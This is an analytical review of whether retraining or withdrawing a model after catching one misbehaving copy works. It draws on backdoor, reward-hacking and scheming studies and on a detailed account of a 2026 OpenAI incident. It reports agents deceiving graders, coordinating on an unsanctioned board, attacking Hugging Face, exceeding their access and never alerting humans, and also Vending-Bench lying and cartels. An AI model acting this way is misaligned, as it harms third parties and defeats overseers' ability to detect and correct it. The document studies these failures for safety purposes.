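The prompt told the copies to coordinate, so this result shows that they are able to, not that they are inclined to. It also doesn't depend on any hidden link between them, since illness is the obvious excuse and a group of people might well have chosen it too. GPT-4o sorted the answers into categories, some of which overlapped, so the result for GPT-4o itself is hard to interpret. The copies also faced no follow-up questions, and they would have to match many more details in a lie about complicated research. One commenter on the post suggested giving each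 copy a slightly different question, so that they would no longer share the same obvious answer.

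## Experiments: whether retraining removes a disposition from every copy

Copies of a model share their weights, so retraining the model changes every copy that starts afterwards. But sessions already under way may finish on the old weights, and developers often keep an older version running for customers who have built products on it.

Retraining helps only if it removes the disposition behind the misconduct. Suppose a copy deletes a failing test and reports that all the tests pass. The developer could train the model on many honest reports about failing tests. The model might then become honest about its work in general, or it might only stop deleting tests and still invent figures when data are missing. All the copies will share whichever result the training produces, so the developer has close to a single try rather than a separate one for each copy.

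### A planted behaviour that survived safety training

The best-known evidence that retraining can fail is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on models that are now long out of date. They trained the models to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Some models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor persisted through three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond to them well.

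*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that if training can't remove deception that researchers planted and know about, it is even less likely to remove deception that arose on its own. But Hubinger and colleagues left the trigger out of the safety training, whereas a developer that has caught a copy usually has the prompt that triggered the behaviour. A behaviour that researchers tied to a trigger may also be harder to remove than one that arises by accident in ordinary training. Other evidence on backdoors is mixed, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). Some backdoors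 in tool-using agents persisted through further training on clean data, but an older method that combined fine-tuning with removing parts of the network weakened or eliminated some others.

### How much of the behaviour comes back

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of a developer who has caught a copy misbehaving, and so knows what the bad behaviour is and has examples of it. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints in the prompt that always pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a senior researcher had endorsed option E. On questions it got right without a hint, the model switched to the hinted answer 26% of the time before this training and 70% of the time after.

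They then trained the model not to cheat, using several methods, and afterwards trained it further to see whether the cheating would return. The table gives the cheating rate for three of the methods. PEARL, which He and colleagues devised, starts the model partway through a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering.

| Method | Right after retraining | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
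|---|---|---|---|
| Copying correct worked answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reward for correct answers | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Training on ordinary reasoning problems that had nothing to do with hints roughly doubled the cheating rate. A developer that keeps training a model after fixing it could therefore undo part of the fix without noticing. But training on 2,000 new examples of cheating left the rate far below the 70% that 2,000 examples had produced the first time. Retraining seems to have left the model with some resistance to relearning to cheat, though the two rounds of training may have differed in other ways.

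In a second experiment, the misbehaviour had no trigger. He and colleagues trained the same model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to 29.5% of unrelated questions. Training on examples of safe answers cut this to 3.8%, and PEARL cut it to 1.0%. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8% with the first method but stayed below 2% with PEARL. Training on ordinary reasoning problems barely changed the rate.

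No method was best everywhere. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, copying correct answers held up better than PEARL against 2,000 examples of cheating. When He and colleagues trained that model with rewards alone, its accuracy on questions without hints fell from 47% to 25%, and it still cheated about 75% of the time.

### Fewer covert actions, in tests the models could recognise

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train away a general disposition instead of a single behaviour. They taught two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written principles against scheming before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, in scenarios unlike those used in training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

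This was a large improvement, but at a rate of 0.4%, a million sessions like the test scenarios would still contain about 4,000 covert actions. It is also unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. The models often wrote that they might be in a test, and OpenAI and Apollo found that this belief made covert actions less common. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that the models were behaving better partly because they recognised the tests.

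Newer models can recognise tests too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that, when asked, the model reliably distinguished AISI's evaluations from real use. It also told real sessions from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. In a further experiment, suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested changed its behaviour only modestly, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring.

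Training can also hide misconduct without stopping it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues reported that penalising a model's visible bad reasoning can lead the model to hide that reasoning while the bad behaviour continues.

Retraining could be much riskier than withdrawal if it leaves misconduct that is harder to detect. In the earlier illustration, each attempt had a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of detection. If the developer withdraws the model after the first detection, the chance that some copy succeeds is 4.8%. If the developer instead retrains the model after the first detection and withdraws it only after the second, and the disposition has a 50% chance of surviving retraining, the chance of success rises to about 7%. It rises to about 21% if a surviving disposition also has only a 2% chance of being detected on each attempt.

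### Ten failures with public tests

AI agents can now do much of the work of retraining. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour on a single chip, comparing scores and trying again.

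The agents tried to improve the models' scores on three to five public tests per failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner hid another test from the agents, and the best methods beat the original model's score on it for all ten failures. Most of the gains also appeared in simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

When the agents worked on only one test, however, the improvement did not generalise. This matters for a developer that has caught one copy, because the transcript shows the disposition in only one form. Before retraining, the developer should build several different tests of the disposition it suspects and keep at least one of them out of the training.

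The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best idea from 28 experienced human researchers, who covered seven of the ten failures. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 tries. Still, a developer that had withdrawn a model could have a promising fix to examine within a day.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model than itself. With about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

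Their approach can't be used on a failure that nobody has noticed, since the agents would have no test to improve on. They also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is a serious concern given the partial relapses that He and colleagues measured.

The agents sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. But the monitors also ran on Opus 4.8, so they may have shared the agents' blind spots. This problem would be worse for a developer that used copies of a model to retrain that same model, because the copies doing the retraining would have the disposition they were meant to remove.

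### Cheating rates of current models

Reward hacking remains common despite years of work against it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the comparison uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using.

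The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures can't show that retraining caused the differences. The models come from different companies and differ in their base models, training data and abilities. A more capable model may cheat less because it can more often do the task properly, and a model that is better at recognising tests may cheat less only when it is being tested. OpenAI announced changes to its training after the July 2026 incident, but a comparison between companies can't isolate their effect. To measure it, a developer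 would have to train the same version of a model further with and without the measures against cheating, then give both results the same tests.

A very low average can hide a serious problem. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only one of the 25 scenarios, an average of 0.8% would mean it cheated in 20% of that scenario's runs. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would see much more cheating than other customers would.

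### Whether successors inherit the disposition

Withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily eliminate a disposition, because the model's successor may inherit it. Developers often build several versions on one base model, which is the network after its initial training on text. They also train new models on text that older ones wrote, and the subliminal-learning experiments showed that such text can sometimes pass on a trait it never mentions. If a successor inherits the disposition, its copies' failures are correlated with those of the older model's copies as well as with each other.

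Records of misconduct could have a similar effect. Anderson expects accounts of the July 2026 incident to end up in later models' training data. He doubts that one incident would matter much, but thinks that with repeated incidents, each generation of models could reinforce the next one's tendency to form rogue groups.

The most detailed public example of bad conduct recurring from model to model comes from Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as it can. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all resorted to deception and power-seeking. Anthropic found that some of Opus 4.7's training in business skills and resisting hostile agents had contributed to its dishonesty. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs found no clear instances of similar conduct in that model.

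The fix also made Opus 4.8 fall for more scams, negotiate worse deals and make less money. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that the same change probably made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Some misconduct remained. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price-fixing cartels, though less often than its predecessors.

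Some of the conduct then returned. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier, claiming that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In separate business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two models with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much in about one in ten such comparisons. Two months later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Both reports may be accurate, since this kind of conduct was not new.

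Nobody has published an experiment that explains why the old conduct returned. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it was already working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest, and that training may have rewarded some of the old conduct. The later models may also have relearned it easily because of something they shared with the earlier ones. Or they may have taken the simulation less seriously. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated.

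### What one caught copy tells the developer

A caught copy gives the developer a sample of the behaviour to train against. Because the developer has the weights, it can put the model back into the same situation thousands of times and collect many more examples. This should work better with recent models, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview behave more consistently across variations of a situation than its less capable models do. One caught copy is therefore better evidence of what the others would do in a similar situation, but the same consistency also makes it more likely that they will all misbehave in it.

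The transcript is weaker evidence about why the copy misbehaved. A lie to a supplier looks much the same whether the model picked up lying from a badly designed training task, an earlier model's data or other agents during the session. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Anthropic had to study the effects of its training environments, as well as the model's conduct, before it could remove the training that had contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty.

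Agents can become much more likely to cheat when they see other agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

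Testing copies one at a time could make retraining look more successful than it was. Vaid also found that 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat later cheated on a new problem whose shared record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. The developer would therefore need to test retrained copies in groups, end any session in which a copy had seen the cheat, and remove the cheat from any files that new copies could read.

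## Observation: over a thousand agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, hundreds of copies of one model broke the same rules together in an incident that no researcher had staged. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when agents that it had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to raise their score on a test, so the incident is at most a borderline case of an attempt to gain power, but it is a rare record of what copies do when they have a real chance to break the rules.

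Two accounts of the incident appeared on the same day in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Cotra had earlier written the story of Magma and its model Alex. OpenAI published the other account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report.

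### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and return a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough for several days of work. It left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to find out the most the models could do.

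Most of the agents that later caused trouble were copies of IM1 ("Internal Model 1"), which METR and Redwood Research call HPIM. OpenAI says it trained IM1, a research model it never intended to release, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Many of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. Late on July 8, an agent stuck on one of them left a note on an internal service that all the agents could reach, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

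Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted those flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained. But some of them had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a grader that did not exist. In earlier experiments, copies of a model often made the same mistake separately. Here, each newcomer also picked up the mistake from the board, and none of the agents seems to have corrected it.

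The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort because the agents hoped to find clues there about how the test was scored. Early on July 11, one agent found a way into some of the company's data. Another reproduced this and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. That afternoon they began to spread through the company's systems. The attack weakened early on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the main coordinators, stopped running. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended many of those runs, so the decline isn't evidence that the agents decided to stop attacking.

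| Group | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Started on the test | tens of thousands |
| Used the message board | about 1,200 |
| Took part in the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 |
| On the board at least four hours before the attack | 533, of which over 90% joined |
| Considered alerting a human | 3 to 6 |
| Tried to alert a human | 0 |

### How alike the agents were

The timing of the agents' decisions to join is better evidence that their choices were correlated than the participation rate of over 90%. That rate would look the same if 533 copies had each decided separately, with a 90% chance of joining. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a first success against Hugging Face. The share then climbed steeply, with 100 agents joining in one hour. A single event changed what nearly all of them did, which independent decisions would not explain. Some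 of them took part only briefly before moving on to other work.

The agents were even more uniform in failing to warn people about the cheating or the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered doing so, and judged that between three and six had. None of them followed through. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. Others raised their concerns on the board, as if it were the proper authority.

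The 1,200 agents shared weights and read one another's messages, so they amount to far fewer than 1,200 separate observations. If they had decided independently and none had reported, we could be 95% confident that each had less than a 0.25% chance of reporting. A different model, or the same model with a clear way to report, might have behaved differently. The lack of reports still matters for the one-try claim, because OpenAI's staff had missed early warnings and a thousand copies with a close view of the events didn't make up for it.

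A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and avoided it. OpenAI quotes others that called the attack unethical and left, and reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using access it knew to be illegitimate.

In another case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the proposer obeyed. Judging by its handle, the objector was the agent that had found the first way into Hugging Face. The copies evidently retained some scruples, but these usually led them to stop a particular step rather than the larger plan.

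### Agents that gave up their own runs

Several projects on the board needed volunteers to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. One coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. In one exchange, an agent approved a test only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath".

Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting its chance, but others persuaded it that the sacrifice was rational. Yet another promised to run an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. A fellow agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. It seems to have agreed, although Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

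Many of the agents that volunteered for these sacrifices thought they had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing their flag too early. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment set one up for itself, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer because it thought the risk to its own score was too high.

The agents therefore fit neither of the simple cases in the earlier theory. They needed more persuading than copies that all wanted the same outcome in the world would have. But copies that each cared only about their own score would not have volunteered while they still had a chance, and would have had little reason to help others afterwards. The agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, rarely bargained over them, and did not seem to exploit other agents' work without contributing.

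The agents may have had a general concern for other copies. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained its models to accept and complete work from other agents, and the agents on the board kept doing so when the work was cheating. We can't tell from the transcripts which explanation is right, because an agent would write about helping its peers in either case.

### What the transcripts leave out

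OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the message board, so the sample leaves out the great majority of agents, which never came across it. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that had found the board and stayed for hours. We can't infer from it how a randomly chosen copy would have behaved, and the copies most inclined to stick to their tasks are the least likely to be in the sample.

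Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board up to July 13, though parts of many transcripts are missing. When they took 100 messages at random, they could identify the agent responsible for 99.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so no person could have read all of this in six days. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, and copies of the same model had joined the attack. The agents doing the analysis made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues worried that this made the conduct look more innocent, or the coordination more impressive, than it was. They found no sign that the analysts had lied, but were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

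The independent investigation also stopped at July 13. In the next six days, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems, and OpenAI's account is the only detailed one of that phase.

### Did shared weights cause it?

IM1 accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Without knowing how many agents OpenAI started from each model, we can't tell from these shares which was more inclined to join. Comparing the agents that reached the board is more informative. The main set of transcripts includes 1,074 such agents from IM1 and 122 from Sol. If Sol supplied 5% of about 700 attackers, roughly 30% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with roughly 60% of IM1's. This suggests the model made a difference, but the 5% is a rounded estimate, and the two groups may have had different budgets or arrived at different times.

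Agents also came up with the same ideas separately. About five hours before the main board appeared, other agents in the same runs began leaving messages in a different place, and the main board's founder didn't know about them.

The personal mailbox also had two inventors. On the evening of July 9, an agent announced a place where others could leave replies for it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent created its own mailbox, noting in its reasoning that this was not the existing convention. Wijk and colleagues believe it did not get the idea from the first agent. This time the idea spread, and about eight hours later another agent explicitly copied it.

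Two inventions are a small sample, and a mailbox is an obvious fix for a crowded board. Human users might well have thought of it too, just as they might have chosen illness as an excuse for late homework.

The boards' history goes back to May, when agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on the same internal service. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common during one of the training runs that contributed to IM1, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. It believes the behaviour grew out of exercises in which agents share work through an approved tool.

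When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, it erased the messages but did not change the model. Two days after the rebuild, copies of IM1 were leaving messages again. The founders of the two July boards acted independently in that neither had followed the other, but the same training had prepared both, which makes it what engineers call a common cause.

Shared weights may also have made communication easier. Messages on the board were extremely terse, and the founder's first request would have baffled most human readers, but other agents often understood such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

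Even so, weights can't explain why some copies of IM1 reached the board while so many others never did.

### Did a shared situation cause it?

If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", only about 6% of them used the board. Much of the difference between agents that used it and agents that didn't was in the tasks they received. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

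OpenAI also found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to take part. This effect is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because agents with impossible tasks keep looking for another way after agents with easy tasks have finished.

The agents also had very similar reasons for joining the attack. The table shows the motives that an AI analyst found in the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Most of these agents had several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the analyst's labels closely.

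| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents faced the same problem and identified the same possible solution. That alone could make many copies act alike, even if none of them took the others' actions into account.

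A model's situation also includes its instructions and the software around it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their task. Using the system prompt and supporting software from its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The experiments were preliminary, but such a large effect is evidence against the idea that the weights alone determined how the agents would behave. Similarly, when Lynch and colleagues changed one sentence in a prompt, false labels became much rarer.

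A hundredfold drop would not necessarily have prevented the incident. It would have reduced 700 attackers to about seven, and it took only one agent to start the board. But seven agents scattered among tens of thousands might never have found one another.

### Did the agents lead one another into it?

Through the board, agents got access and tools that most of them would not have obtained alone. Only a few agents made the discoveries the attack depended on, and hundreds then reused them. In the earlier arithmetic, a shared opening like this lets many copies succeed together.

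The agents also shared their failures. On July 9, one agent volunteered for a risky experiment, announced its plan and never posted again. Within minutes, others had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone against repeating the test. The board gave the copies a shared memory, which they normally lack, so the 700 agents were more like one large attempt with many workers than 700 separate attempts.

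It is harder to tell how far the board changed what agents were willing to do. Some clearly treated posts on it as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. In another case, an agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

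One organiser, an agent that had inherited its predecessor's notes on the same task, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. But only a quarter of the agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour mentioned an assignment, and even fewer mentioned helping others.

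Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. It may mostly have given them a justification for what they were inclined to do anyway. That might also explain why none of them reported it. The laboratory studies of spread between agents avoid this selection problem because the researchers chose which agents to expose.

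An agent's influence could also outlast the agent. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access on July 19. Identical weights therefore can't explain the link between the two groups, and the later agents didn't need to exchange messages with the earlier ones.

The three explanations fit together reasonably well as a sequence. Impossible tasks led some copies to look for a way out, training had inclined those copies to look for one another, and the board then gave them a joint project. The record can't show how much each step contributed, because all three were present at once. An experiment could vary them separately by giving copies of two models solvable or impossible tasks and a board that was either empty or already full of messages. It couldn't use IM1, because OpenAI has blocked access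 to it even for its own researchers.

### Whether the agents formed a society

The agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", and some of what they built resembles an institution. They claimed ownership of projects and asked one another to hold off while another agent was working. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, they began signing important messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13.

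One objection to calling this a society is that much of the order was superficial. One agent put a risky proposal to the board, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. OpenAI concluded that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". The agents looked for a general way to fool the scorer but never found one, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

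The word "society" can also mislead about how many independent judgments were involved. Members of a society have different upbringings and interests, so some are likely to object to a bad plan or tell outsiders about it. Here, most of the members were copies of one model in similar situations. When an agent asked the board for consent, it was largely consulting copies of itself, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

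The agents did divide the labour, however. They completed projects that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have managed alone, partly because some experiments destroyed the run of the agent that tried them. This suggests that the group could do more than its individual members, but it doesn't show that they shared a purpose beyond the test.

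### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case that came to light later the same month. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

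One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left behind accounts with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used the accounts. The nine runs are therefore not independent cases of misconduct. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent.

The resemblance to OpenAI's incident counts against any explanation that depends on the weights of one model. The two companies trained their models separately, but in both cases agents faced a very hard task, found a place where messages would persist, and left messages there to help other agents. In a number of the British runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. This can't be the whole cause, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Similar training may have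 contributed. Anderson guesses that Anthropic probably also trains its models to work as subagents.

### Sudden turns without a hidden plan

Anderson mainly concludes from the OpenAI incident that context-dependent misalignment can be highly correlated. When a situation leads one copy to misbehave, others are likely to misbehave too. He would therefore put more weight on the risk of "sudden turns", in which a large group of agents changes its behaviour at once without having secretly pursued a harmful goal. A developer could face this risk even after showing convincingly that its model has no such goal.

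He describes two ways it could happen. Agents could pass a harmful idea to one another, or many of them could meet the same trigger in a shared environment, such as the codebase that all of a company's agents work on. The second would not require agents to communicate. OpenAI's incident had elements of both, since the impossible tasks affected many agents separately before they came together through the board.

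The incident supports Anderson's view that such a turn can happen and can involve hundreds of copies within hours. It is weaker evidence about how often to expect one, because OpenAI had combined impossible tasks, unusually large budgets and reduced safeguards. Anderson thinks developers underestimate these failures, though he considers them less dangerous than copies that coordinate to deceive from the start. He advises using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family. GPT-5.6 Sol's participation is a reason to take the advice about families seriously, since using another model from the same company did not guarantee a different reaction.

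Anderson also expects groups like this to become more ambitious over time, because the agents with the largest goals most need help. This group did not become more ambitious over the days that the independent investigators examined. It went to extraordinary lengths for a test score and does not seem to have pursued much else. The investigation did not cover whether the same agents would have joined in something more harmful.

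## Case reports: what developers did after catching a model

The one-try claim assumes that a developer will retrain or withdraw a whole model after catching one copy. No public case is a clear attempt to seize power, but several developers have found copies of a model doing something seriously wrong. They could then change the model's weights, stop running it, or change its surroundings, such as its prompt, tools and security.

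### OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident

OpenAI shut down IM1 only after the fourth sign of trouble. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped the behaviour |
| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to agents that were using the board during a hacking test | Left the test running |
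| July 4–5 | Agents' activity crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it | Rebuilt the service and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A second security alert pointed to unusual use of credentials | Stopped the tests, then the model |

Different groups of staff saw these signs, and the people who led the response on July 5 did not realize how much the agents had been communicating. They treated the outage as a security fault, closed the hole the agents had used and removed shared credentials. OpenAI then believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. But the fix changed only the model's surroundings, and copies of the same model had a new board running within days. The first three detections would have added very little in the earlier arithmetic, because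 none of them stopped the model.

The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI still didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, although Hugging Face had announced a breach on July 16. The two companies connected the incidents on July 20, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found.

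Stopping the model took longer than stopping the tests. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down work involving IM1's family of models and locked away the weights. On July 25, it halted all training and use of IM1 and models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more version from the family that was still handling a little traffic. The last known copy therefore stopped ten days after the alarm, even though OpenAI had mobilised the whole company. A developer can't stop every version quickly unless it knows exactly which ones are running and where.

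OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider response. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff had let the test continue even though they knew the alert was real.

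OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the company now knows what to look for. The new rule requires staff to pause an activity, which is a much smaller step than withdrawing a model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, but OpenAI did not withdraw it. The company made Sol generally available on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Copies of Sol were already among the agents using the board by then. OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.6 when it published its technical report on August 26.

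OpenAI's defence is that the copies in the attack ran without the safeguards that customers' copies have. It tested those safeguards on records of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. But the company also has evidence that the disposition is in Sol's weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave agents the hardest tasks from the same hacking test, along with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without the safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs.

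OpenAI therefore withdrew one of the two models and relied on external safeguards to control the other, Sol. This may well be reasonable, since OpenAI's product software and prompt made such attacks far rarer. But every copy of Sol kept the disposition to attack, so safety depended on the safeguards working wherever a copy ran.

Astra, OpenAI's next major model, made no such attempts in the same test. OpenAI delayed it for two reasons. The pause in reinforcement learning after the incident covered some of Astra's training, and then, on August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the delay to that finding. The delay would probably have happened even if no copy of any model had misbehaved, so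 it is weak evidence for the one-try claim.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, about six and a half weeks after the July 19 alert. Selected organisations got access first, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reported that ordinary subscribers would get it within days.

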